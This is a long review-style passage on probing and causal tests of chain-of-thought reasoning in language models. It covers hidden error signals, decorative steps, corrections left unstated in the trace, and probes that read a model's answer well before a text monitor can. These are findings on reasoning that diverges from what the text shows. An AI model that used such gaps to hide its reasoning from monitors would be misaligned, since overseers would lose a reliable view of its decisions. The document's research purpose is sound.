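In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in the result. They trained linear probes on 100 competition problems to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the hidden state from the first reasoning step reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a TF-IDF classifier using the words of that step. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, the model gave an average of 4.55 for wrong traces and 4.87 for correct ones.

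The first-step result is rather imprecise. It comes from 89 traces, with a 95% interval of 0.634 to 0.840, and Yuan and colleagues give no interval for the gap between the probe and the word classifier. As in Jeong and colleagues' comparison, the word classifier had less context than the probe. Here it had no access to the question, so the gap could largely reflect the difficulty of the problem.

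Yuan and colleagues checked for this, but with complete traces. They generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, wrong attempts had higher error scores, with a Cohen's d of 0.55. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.95 across problems. For a 14-billion-parameter model, d was only 0.13. For a distilled R1 model, which the study calls RL-trained, d was −0.30, meaning that right attempts had slightly higher error scores than wrong ones, though only 14 problems had both outcomes. The test doesn't establish whether first-step scores also differ between right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

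The claim that the errors are invisible in the text is also too strong. In one example, a model works out how much milk a farmer collects in a week by multiplying the daily amount by 30. The probe gives this trace an error score of 0.932, while the model rates its confidence at 5 out of 5. The mistake may not show up in word counts, but anyone who reads the sentence can see it.

### Four attempts to correct errors

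Yuan and colleagues conclude from four experiments that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates an error without helping to produce or prevent one.

In the first, they subtracted α times the hidden state's component along the probe's direction. At α = 1, which removes the component completely, accuracy rose by two points in the 3-billion-parameter model and one point in the 7-billion-parameter model. Larger values also had small effects, except that α = 8 lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points.

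The researchers also generated up to 12 attempts at each problem and used the probe to choose one. With 12 attempts, the smaller model's chosen answers were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for a majority vote. The larger model's chosen answers were right 70% of the time, slightly less often than randomly chosen ones. At least one attempt was correct on about 90% of the problems.

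Self-correction worked no better. Asking the models to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and asking them to revise only the answers the researchers knew were wrong raised it by just one point.

Finally, they inserted hidden states from correct traces into new attempts at the same problem. Blending the two states equally reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero. Subtracting the error direction in the larger model raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, which matches 5 and 7 correct out of 15, so the improvement may be due to chance.

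Removing the component, the most relevant of these experiments, gave no sign that the model relies on this direction. But the same information could exist elsewhere in the hidden state, and Sadeghi and Becker's work suggests that a probe's direction is often a poor choice for steering. The inserted states mostly broke the model, so we can learn little from them about what the error signal normally does. Choosing among attempts and asking for revisions don't test causation.

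When the probe chooses among attempts at the same problem, it can't use differences in problem difficulty. Its choices are then close to random, as one would expect if it mainly distinguishes hard problems from easy ones.

### The next candidate or the final answer

A probe for the final answer can also succeed because the model is about to write that answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) designed a test that separates the answer the model is about to write from the one it eventually chooses.

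Han and colleagues used an artificial reasoning task with several candidate answers. The candidates appear in the same role and in random order, so surface cues don't reveal the right one. Two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote out their reasoning before answering. The researchers kept traces that ended correctly but named a wrong candidate before first naming the right one, and took the hidden state at the token just before that wrong name.

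At this point, the next candidate the model will write differs from its final answer. The researchers trained a separate small reader of the same type for each target. Each reader maps the hidden state and a vector for each candidate into a shared four-dimensional space, then picks the candidate that fits best.

The two targets have different chance levels. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next candidate is always a wrong one here, so a reader could succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time just by learning to avoid the right answer. Han and colleagues subtract these chance levels before comparing the two:

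emission gap = (accuracy for next candidate − its chance level) − (accuracy for final answer − its chance level)

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The reader almost always identified the name the model was about to write, but it identified the final answer little better than chance. In Llama, the gap between the two was 0.575. In Qwen, the pattern held from layer 20 through layer 32, the last, so it isn't confined to the layer where the model must produce a word.

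The final answer became readable only as the model was about to state it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the reader identified it 18% of the time, which is about chance. This rose to 39% at four tokens before and 86% at one token before. Researchers who tested only the last position could easily mistake a signal of the next word for a decision about the answer.

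A reader might also fail because it is too weak. To check this, Han and colleagues added the right answer's vector to the hidden states. The reader identified the right answer 22.1% of the time with nothing added, 31.7% with the vector at one-tenth strength, and 97.5% at full strength. It could therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, but the model may encode its choice in another form. The model may also not have worked out the answer yet, since the task requires several deductions.

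An exploratory experiment supports the distinction between the next word and the final answer. Han and colleagues replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the hidden state before another candidate's name. Qwen then wrote the other name 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement.

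They also tried steering along the reader's gradient. This changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model writes its final answer, which should have been the easiest place to change it. They therefore draw no causal conclusion from that experiment. Yuan and colleagues report no similar check that their interventions could have worked.

### When the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also found a clear counterexample. They ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on general-knowledge multiple-choice questions and used a reader that could attend to the whole trace so far. They tested every position where the next option letter in the trace differed from the model's final answer.

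This time the reader was much better at predicting the final answer than the next letter. At layer 22, it exceeded a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 0.628 for the final answer and by 0.230 for the next letter, a difference of 0.398 (interval 0.336 to 0.459).

The reader could predict the model's final answer even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, scoring 0.402 above the baseline. It was tracking the model's choice rather than the correct answer, since on the 102 questions that the model got wrong, it gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time.

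The next letter is harder to predict than the final answer because it keeps changing throughout a trace, while the final answer stays the same. When Han and colleagues adjusted for how much room each score had to improve, the final answer still scored much higher.

It isn't clear why the result reversed, because the model, the task, the reader and the choice of positions all differ from the first experiment. An attempt to vary them separately failed because the probes for the next candidate didn't train reliably on the artificial task. The result may have reversed because a model can often answer a knowledge question almost immediately but has to work through a chain of deductions. The counterexample still shows that answer probes sometimes detect something other than the next word.

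### Finding the step that fails

Predicting that a trace will fail is less useful than knowing where it goes wrong. Subhnil and colleagues tried to find that step with probes on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They let each model continue from various points in an incorrect trace, usually eight times, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They then defined

V*ₜ = the highest success rate at step t or any later step

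failing step = the first t at which V*ₜ ≤ 0.1

For example, suppose the success rates at steps 0 to 4 are 0.5, 0, 0.375, 0 and 0. Then V* is 0.5, 0.375, 0.375, 0 and 0, so the failing step is step 3. The zero at step 1 doesn't count, because the trace was still recoverable at step 2.

If the failing step is step 0, the problem was too hard for the model from the start. If V* never falls to 0.1, the trace was a near miss, and another attempt might well succeed. The remaining traces were recoverable until the failing step.

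The earlier comparison with a text baseline involved a probe trained only on whether the final answer was correct. Subhnil and colleagues counted an incorrect trace as missed if this probe rated it at least 50% likely to be correct:

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model from the start | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Derailed by one step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

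The probe was least likely to detect the failures that the model couldn't recover from. When a random derailed trace from the 8-billion-parameter model was compared with a random near miss, the probe rated the derailed trace more likely to be correct 76% of the time.

A second probe used the same hidden states, but its training targets for incorrect traces were the success rates of the continuations. It rated the derailed trace higher only 40% of the time. In the smaller model, the figure was 67% for the first probe and 36% for the second. The probes also differed in their attention, weighting of steps and training schedule, so the change of target may not fully explain the difference. But two probes can rank the traces in opposite orders from the same hidden states, so it would be a mistake to treat either probe's score as the model's own confidence.

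The probes were no better than a very simple rule at finding the failing step. Failing steps tend to come late, about 70% of the way through a trace in the smaller model. The rule uses only the number of steps L and one fitted fraction f:

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded

With f = 0.7 and 21 steps, the rule always predicts step 14. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained to find the failing step from the complete trace averaged 46.3% and didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes did slightly better than the rule under one of two training schemes, so the probes may capture some information that the rule doesn't. In the larger model, the only probe tested for this did worse than the rule.

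The labels are probably part of the problem. With so few continuations from each point, it's hard to be sure where a trace became unrecoverable. For about half the traces, the hidden states used for the last step also came from an earlier step. Searching directly with continuations came within two steps of the failing step 80.4% of the time, but this isn't a fair comparison because the search used the same continuations that had defined that step.

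### Entropy as a cheap forecast

A model's uncertainty about its next token is available without a probe. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.06. Entropy depends only on the final token probabilities, so it's a natural baseline for any probe meant to detect problems inside the model.

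Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, made this comparison using physics problems with irrelevant details. One problem was to find the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, with the area of the laboratory floor also given. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 36 joules, whatever the area. But changing the area from 10 to 80 square metres reduced the probability it assigned to that answer by a factor of about 2.8.

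They built 155 groups of four problems that differed only in a detail of this kind, and used computer algebra to check that the detail couldn't affect the answer. In half of the 140 groups in the main set, the probability dropped substantially. They then tested whether a probe could predict which groups these were from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

Its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier using entropy and 0.651 for one using the words of the prompt. The difference of 0.033 from the entropy classifier had a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the study doesn't show which of the two is better. When both were set to raise false alarms on 10% of the stable groups, the entropy classifier missed fewer of the sensitive groups (64% against 71%). An ordinary correctness probe scored 0.766, which suggests that much of the signal again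 reflects difficulty.

Probes and a baseline also performed similarly further into a trace. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) predicted whether a distilled model would finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens. At nine points between tokens 50 and 300, probes had AUROCs of 0.561 to 0.615, while a baseline using entropy, repetition and token count had AUROCs of 0.533 to 0.595. The probes' average advantage was 0.035 (p = 0.063). They also subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so 0.45 would become 0.55, which can make guessing look slightly better than chance.

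### What a forecast has to beat

Researchers who claim to predict backtracking from hidden states should compare their probe with at least two baselines. One should use only the text, with the same context as the probe, and another should use the entropy of the next token, fitted to the same labels. Researchers should compare each baseline with the probe on the same examples and give an interval for the difference, as Mishra and colleagues did. Comparing attempts at the same problem would help to rule out problem difficulty as an explanation.

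The remaining baseline is the text the model is about to write. Ward and colleagues derived their steering vector from hidden states well before the word "Wait", but the vector may still have reflected the rest of a tentative sentence. To test this, one could train the same kind of probe to predict the next few words, then check whether the backtracking forecast remains accurate among passages where those words are similar. Forecasts of tool calls need the same test.

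Even a forecast that beats every baseline doesn't show that the outcome is already fixed, because each token is usually chosen partly at random. If the model backtracks in 30 of 100 continuations from the same point, the best forecast at that point is about 30%. Suppose that half the points in a dataset have a 30% chance of leading to backtracking and the other half have a 70% chance. A forecast that gives these chances exactly has an AUROC of 0.70, even though the outcome is still open at every point.

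Running many continuations from the same point is therefore a better way than probing to find out when a model's outcome is fixed. If nearly all of them end the same way, the outcome is largely fixed, even if no probe can detect it. Changing the hidden state at that point and running the continuations again would test whether a particular signal helps fix the outcome. But a probe takes much less compute, and a rough estimate of which traces are likely to fail may be enough for monitoring.

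## Checks that are written but unused, and revisions that are never written

Predicting that an answer will be wrong doesn't show whether the checks in a trace affect the answer. A model can write out a check and then answer exactly as it would have without it. It can also switch answers without writing anything about the switch, and word counts don't detect either case.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examined traces from eight models and found that most reflections after a first candidate answer reaffirmed it. In most cases, less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Models also reflected more on easier problems, where they had less to correct.

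These counts don't show that the checks were empty, because a real check of a correct answer also leaves it unchanged.

### Scoring a step by its effect

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues replace the text label with a measure of causal effect, the True Thinking Score (TTS). They change the numbers in one sentence of a trace by up to 3, then ask for an answer at once by adding "The final result is". What they record is the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full, unaltered trace. They do this with the earlier sentences intact and again with the earlier numbers altered too:

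TTS = ½ (|A₁| + |A₀|)

A₁ is the change in probability when the earlier sentences are intact, and A₀ is the change when they are altered.

In the trace for x + 5 = 17, suppose the check is "12 + 5 = 17, yes" and the altered version is "12 + 5 = 19, yes". With the earlier sentences intact, the probability that the model answers 12 might be 0.98 with the original check and 0.96 with the altered one. If the earlier text is changed to give x = 14, the probabilities might be 0.30 and 0.10. The score is the average of the two differences, ½ (0.02 + 0.20) = 0.11. Without the second comparison, almost any check of a correct solution would seem useless, because the solution already supports the answer.

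Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B are decorative, as are about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. The Nemotron model kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps in its traces. Most of the decorative steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one trigonometry problem, altering a check changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

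But a sentence can also score low because asking for the answer immediately misses any effect the sentence has on later reasoning. For example, one low-scoring passage that the paper labels as backtracking begins "Another approach is to multiply", which may matter only once the model has followed the new approach. Resampling the rest of the trace, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) does, can capture such delayed effects.

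The model may also detect that 12 + 5 = 19 is false and not use it, in which case the sentence gets a low score even though the model processed it.

### A direction for using a step

Zhao and colleagues then looked for a hidden-state direction that separates the two kinds of step. They took the hidden state at the last token of each step and computed the difference between the mean for steps scoring at least 0.9 and the mean for steps scoring zero.

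The high threshold selects unusual sentences. The score averages |A₁| and |A₀|, neither of which can exceed 1, so a score of 0.9 requires both to be at least 0.8. Such a sentence nearly determines the answer even when all the earlier numbers are wrong. Many of these sentences probably state the final result, so the direction may partly represent "this is the result" instead of "use this step".

There were two main tests, both on problems that the model would get right without the altered step:

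- In the engagement test, the model still answers correctly after reading an altered step. The researchers add the direction to that step's tokens and count how often the answer becomes wrong.
- In the disengagement test, the altered step has misled the model. They subtract the direction and count how often the correct answer returns.

They built the direction from AMC competition problems and applied it to MATH and AIME as well. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that flipped in the engagement test, then in the disengagement test, at each method's best layer. The Qwen model (7 billion parameters) and the Llama model (8 billion) are distilled from R1, and the Nemotron model has 1.5 billion parameters. "DropStep" is a direction built the same way from a simpler score, the effect of deleting a step.

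| Problems | Model | TTS direction | Attention scaling | Random vector | DropStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Qwen | 55.0 / 55.7 | 6.2 / 25.0 | 4.0 / 26.9 | 1.5 / 28.6 |
| AMC | Llama | 17.6 / 35.3 | 24.8 / 20.5 | 3.5 / 20.6 | 10.5 / 32.4 |
| AMC | Nemotron | 35.7 / 54.5 | 5.1 / 27.2 | 4.5 / 45.5 | 9.0 / 45.4 |
| MATH | Qwen | 49.8 / 69.2 | 10.0 / 23.9 | 2.0 / 30.2 | 2.5 / 17.7 |
| MATH | Llama | 14.0 / 54.2 | 7.5 / 35.4 | 5.0 / 47.9 | 11.0 / 52.1 |
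| MATH | Nemotron | 59.5 / 56.3 | 21.7 / 42.7 | 21.5 / 44.6 | 6.5 / 45.1 |
| AIME | Qwen | 55.5 / 53.6 | 9.3 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 21.4 | 1.5 / 14.3 |
| AIME | Llama | 38.0 / 47.1 | 6.3 / 35.2 | 2.5 / 29.4 | 5.0 / 41.1 |
| AIME | Nemotron | 39.0 / 91.2 | 12.0 / 70.6 | 6.5 / 76.5 | 4.5 / 79.5 |

Flip rates on MATH and AIME were mostly similar to or higher than those on AMC, so the direction transfers well. It also had an effect in the middle layers on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. For that dataset, GPT-5 changed the content of the reasoning (for example, "bookstores" became "train stations").

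The disengagement results are less impressive when compared with those from random vectors. On AIME, a random vector restored the Nemotron model's correct answer 76.5% of the time. Almost any disturbance to a misleading sentence may be enough to stop it from misleading the model.

Random vectors had much less effect in the engagement test, so that test is the better evidence. However, it counts any wrong answer as a flip, including errors that could mean steering merely disrupted the model. Counting only the wrong answer that follows from the altered number would be more convincing.

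### Use or attention?

Adding the direction increased attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%. The direction might therefore only make a sentence more prominent to later layers.

The attention-scaling baseline tests this possibility by multiplying the attention to a step by 100, or setting it to zero, at one layer. Scaling had a much weaker effect than adding the direction in the Qwen model, but a stronger effect in the Llama model's engagement test on AMC. The comparison isn't quite fair, because scaling acts at a single layer while a steered hidden state can change attention at every later layer. A cleaner experiment would add the direction while holding all attention weights at their original values. Any remaining flips would have to come from a change in the content of the step.

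In the experiment closest to the behavior of interest, Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the model wrote a correct self-check but followed earlier incorrect steps to a wrong answer. Adding the direction to the check's hidden states recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases at the best layer. However, the model might only have copied a number from the check, which is much simpler than comparing two results and rejecting one.

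### Corrections missing from the trace

The opposite mismatch is a revision that the trace doesn't mention. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5 write the start of a trace with an arithmetic error, then had reasoning models continue it. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day, their owner uses 3 for breakfast and 4 for muffins, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error was 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter distilled model reached a total of $20, ended its trace, and then gave the correct answer of $18.

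Three distilled models corrected the error only after the trace on 55–78% of the grade-school problems and within the trace on fewer than 6%, whereas Qwen3-4B corrected it within the trace on 42.7% and only afterward on 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction, but it is partly visible. In their examples, the model redoes the sum in its final answer ("3 + 4 = 7") without acknowledging the mistake. When they hid the question so that the model couldn't solve the problem afresh, the 32-billion-parameter model still recovered 67% of the time, compared with 74% when it could see the question. But the faulty trace still contained the 3 and the 4, so redoing the sum remained easy. Without planted errors, the models went from a wrong trace to a right answer on at most 1.9% of problems.

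This result shows that distilled models often don't follow an incorrect sum in their own trace. Some supposedly decorative steps may have low True Thinking Scores for this reason, which makes low scores harder to interpret.

A probe on hidden states classified whether the model had recovered from an error, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on grade-school problems. But the hidden states were averaged over the final answer, which already contains the right or wrong result. A probe on the last token of the trace would be a better test of whether the model had detected the error before writing the correction.

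Phan and colleagues also built a "critique vector", the difference of means between recovered runs and ordinary correct runs. They added it while models looked for the first mistake in worked math solutions. Accuracy rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points in all four models, and it fell when they subtracted the vector. These results are better evidence of a checking strategy than a rise in the use of "wait", because the models had to accept correct solutions as well as find errors in faulty ones.

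The gains are small, however, and may not be specific to the critique vector. On a second benchmark, the vector raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2.3 points, while subtracting the input embedding of the word "wrong" raised it by 3.7.

### Reversals without any written reasoning

Some models do extra computation without writing a reasoning trace. Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its hidden states through the same four layers many times before it produces a token. Training varied the number of passes, so the model's output layers can turn the state after any pass into a prediction.

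In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) used this to record Huginn's leading answer after each of 30 passes. They wrote 260 questions with four options and presented each in 25 different orders. They counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row, and a different option later led for at least three passes and was the final answer. For example, on a question about how starfish are classified, the leading answer changed from "fish" to "echinoderm".

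Reversals occurred in 32% of runs when all the wrong options were plausible. Runs with reversals had "34% higher accuracy" than the others, but the paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Because 52% of reversals ended at the correct answer, a gap of 34 points would put the other runs at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A relative increase would put them at about 39%, which seems more likely. Either way, the two groups may have differed in ways other than the reversal.

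Cui and Ye also checked which answers the model abandoned, ranking the wrong options by how similar their meaning was to the question:

| Abandoned answer | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Most similar wrong option | 72% |
| Second most similar | 22% |
| Least similar | 6% |

They compare the 72% with a chance level of 25%, but the table includes only the three wrong options, so one in three is a fairer baseline. They conclude that the model corrects superficial matches, but to support this, they would need to know how often the most similar wrong option also led early in runs without a reversal. If Huginn usually starts with that option, most changes of answer will be away from it, whether or not the model has detected an error.

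Other studies of Huginn suggest a less humanlike process. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that changes to its hidden states had an effect only within about two passes. Huginn receives the input again on each pass and recomputes its internal content from it, so an early preference for "fish" may have little influence on the final answer. Later passes would then be computing a better estimate from the question rather than detecting and rejecting an earlier mistake. One could test this by forcing a different option into the lead early on and checking whether the final answer changes.

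Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for step-by-step calculation in Huginn on problems such as (9 + 8) × 2. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should become likely before the final result. Instead, both became more likely together in the early passes. Increasing the number of passes from 4 to 32 raised accuracy on grade-school problems only from 3.1% to 4.9%, compared with at least 24.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

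### Do written revisions match shifts in the answer?

For models that do write a trace, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tracked the answer predicted from hidden states as the trace progressed, mainly in the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and the harder GPQA-Diamond, which tests graduate-level science.

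Their probe learns how much weight to give each token so far, combines the hidden states using these weights, and predicts which of four options the model will give as its final answer. For R1 on MMLU, the probe was 88% accurate on average over all positions in the trace. A linear probe on one token reached 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%.

For comparison, a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the same partial traces and either named the answer that the model seemed to favour or replied "N/A". On MMLU, the probe could often identify the answer from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. It is unlikely that the probe succeeded this early because the model was about to state the answer. On GPQA, the probe and the monitor improved at more similar rates.

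Part of the early gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which told it not to solve the question and to avoid early guesses, while the probe had access to everything the model had computed from the question. A stronger text baseline could have answered many of the easy questions without reading the trace. Still, R1 often gave the same final answer when the researchers cut its trace short, which supports the conclusion that it didn't need much of the later text.

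Boppana and colleagues also asked Gemini to mark backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations, which they call inflection points. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe assigned the final answer at least 90% probability throughout. These traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

The abstract's claim that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts is too strong, because they also occurred in the steady traces, about half as often. The steady traces probably also came from easier questions, which could explain some of the difference.

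The match is weaker at the level of individual steps. The researchers counted a shift when the leading answer's probability changed by at least 20 percentage points between consecutive steps, then checked whether an inflection point followed within ten steps. The gap in the table measures how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed over the trace. A gap of zero means that both improved at the same rate.

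| Model | Questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Reconsiderations after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | MMLU (easier) | 0.417 | About twice as common as without a shift |
| R1 | GPQA (harder) | 0.012 | No clear difference |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU (easier) | 0.435 | 59%, against 35% without a shift |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA (harder) | 0.227 | Less common than without a shift |

Surprisingly, the timing matches worse on the harder questions, where the written reasoning seems more necessary. The probe may be partly responsible, since the researchers trained it on MMLU, and on GPQA it was only 68% accurate for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. A model can also backtrack on part of a derivation without changing which option it favours. The results varied considerably with the window size and the threshold for a shift, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent local relationship.

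In individual traces, the match can be clear. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe's probability for one answer rose to 90% while R1 was following the rules of Python 2. The probe's prediction then changed at around the point where R1 wrote about the difference between the versions. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

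Cheng and colleagues also found that hidden states can contain information that a model's statements lack. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, stated confidence barely correlated with whether the model was about to commit (0.09 in Olmo 3 and −0.03 in Qwen3), while the projection of the hidden states onto the confidence direction had correlations of 0.36 and 0.58.

### Behavior in the text and in the hidden states

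The table gives the best evidence for each combination. The evidence comes from different models and measures, so it can't show how common each combination is.

| | Internal change or use | No sign of internal change or use |
|---|---|---|
| Check or revision in the text | R1's answer to the Python question changed in the trace and in the probe at about the same time (Boppana and colleagues). Across many traces, the timing is inconsistent. | Models sometimes wrote a correct check and still followed an earlier error. Steering the check's hidden states recovered up to about 51% of these answers (Zhao and colleagues). |
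| No check or revision in the text | Huginn reversed its leading answer in 32% of runs without writing any reasoning (Cui and Ye), though it may not have detected an error. | In the 41% of R1's MMLU traces where the probe stayed at or above 90%, about 98% of steps had no inflection point (Boppana and colleagues). |

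## Attention patterns that pick out pivotal sentences

A written check can affect the rest of a trace only through attention, so attention weights might show which checks and changes of plan a model later uses. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues explored this in *Thought Anchors*, the study that sorts sentences into eight categories. They looked for "thought anchors", sentences with an outsized influence on what follows. For each of ten mathematics problems, they used one correct and one incorrect trace from a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

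### From token weights to receiver heads

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and the distilled Qwen model has 1,920 heads in total. Each head computes its own attention weights. Within a head, a token's weights on itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1.

To compare sentences instead of tokens, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights from every token of a later sentence to every token of an earlier one. If the later sentence has two tokens and the earlier one has three, this is an average of six weights. Doing this for every pair of sentences gives a matrix for each head, with a row for each later sentence and a column for each earlier one. They then averaged each column to get the earlier sentence's score for that head, leaving out the four sentences right after it because tokens attend strongly to nearby text anyway.

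Some heads spread their attention over the whole trace, while others keep returning to a few sentences. Kurtosis measures this difference. It is high when a few scores lie far from the rest:

kurtosis = average of (s − m)⁴ / [average of (s − m)²]²

Here s is a sentence's score and m is the mean of all the scores. Take two invented heads and six sentences, with scores in thousandths:

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Kurtosis |
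|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 10 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Concentrated | 2 | 2 | 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.2 |

Both heads have a mean score of 10, but the concentrated head gives most of its attention to sentence 3. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads" and used the top 16 in their main analysis. A sentence's receiver-head score is its average score across these heads.

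Kurtosis also depends on the length of the trace. With six sentences it can't exceed 4.2, but with 100 sentences a head that attends to only one of them has a kurtosis of 98. Comparing heads on the same trace is therefore reasonable, but comparing models whose traces differ in length is risky.

Heads with high kurtosis on one half of the data tended to have it on the other half too (a split-half reliability of 0.67). The top 16 heads also scored sentences similarly, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for random heads. Much of the agreement must therefore come from something that affects heads in general, such as a sentence's position or length.

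Receiver heads attended more to sentences that make plans, express uncertainty or check earlier work than to sentences that recall facts or do calculations. This is the main reason to think these heads are related to backtracking and verification.

### Resampling as a yardstick

A high attention weight need not mean a large effect. A head's output is

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where a is the weight on a token and v is the vector that the head takes from it. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes only 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. Later layers may also ignore the output.

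Bogdan and colleagues therefore needed a measure of influence that doesn't use attention weights. They had the model rewrite the trace 100 times from just before a given sentence, then picked out the versions in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original. (They used a separate embedding model for this and counted a cosine similarity below 0.8 as different.) The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of final answers:

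importance = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability of an answer after a different sentence, and q is its probability after the original. Suppose the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations from the original sentence and 20 in the rest. After a different sentence, it answers 19 in 30% of continuations and 20 in the rest. The importance is 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be zero if the distribution of answers were the same after both sentences.

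One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model multiplies five digits by four binary digits each and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three. It expresses some doubt, then suggests converting the number to decimal first, which leads to the correct answer of 19. This suggestion had the highest importance in the trace.

The True Thinking Score forces an answer right after that sentence, so it would miss this delayed effect. Forcing an answer favours sentences that compute something, since a model can use a finished sum immediately. Resampling favours sentences that set out a plan, and it tends to make a sum look unimportant because a model that skips the sum in one sentence will often do it in the next.

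In both the distilled Qwen model and a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, plans and expressions of uncertainty (which include backtracking) had higher resampling importance than computation and recalled facts. Self-checking sentences had fairly low importance in the Qwen model, although receiver heads attended strongly to them. Their low importance fits the evidence that most checks confirm an answer the model already has. Attention to a check is therefore not a good guide to whether the check changes the answer.

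KL divergence, which resampling uses to measure a sentence's importance, is never negative, so random variation makes the sentence look more important than it is, especially when fewer than ten of the replacements differ in meaning. Removed content can also reappear later in the trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many interventions it takes to keep a sentence's content out, and measures importance with the content gone completely. It also reports that replacements written by the model itself had larger effects than handwritten ones, which the model often ignored or corrected. Measures based on edited text, such as the True Thinking Score, may therefore underestimate the importance of some sentences.

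The low importance of computation steps may not generalize either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses 50 continuations from each step and a stricter rule. A step counts only if there is at least a 95% probability that it changed the chance of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In correct traces from Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, computation and uncertainty steps passed this test most often.

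### How closely attention follows influence

Bogdan and colleagues also used resampling to measure how one sentence affects a later one. They compared how often the model writes a sentence similar to the later one when the earlier sentence is kept and when it is resampled. In a problem about counting the digits 4 and 8 in page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of "Let me go through each step again" by 0.32.

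That looks like evidence of real checking, and the doubt did influence what the model wrote. But a sentence can start a round of checking without the model finding its error. Here the model had counted 48 fours in the units place, where there are 49, and the trace still ended in a wrong answer.

The receiver-head score correlated only weakly with a sentence's average effect on later sentences (0.22, using the top 64 heads), though the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, then for two random sentences from a trace, the one with the higher receiver-head score has the larger effect about 57% of the time.

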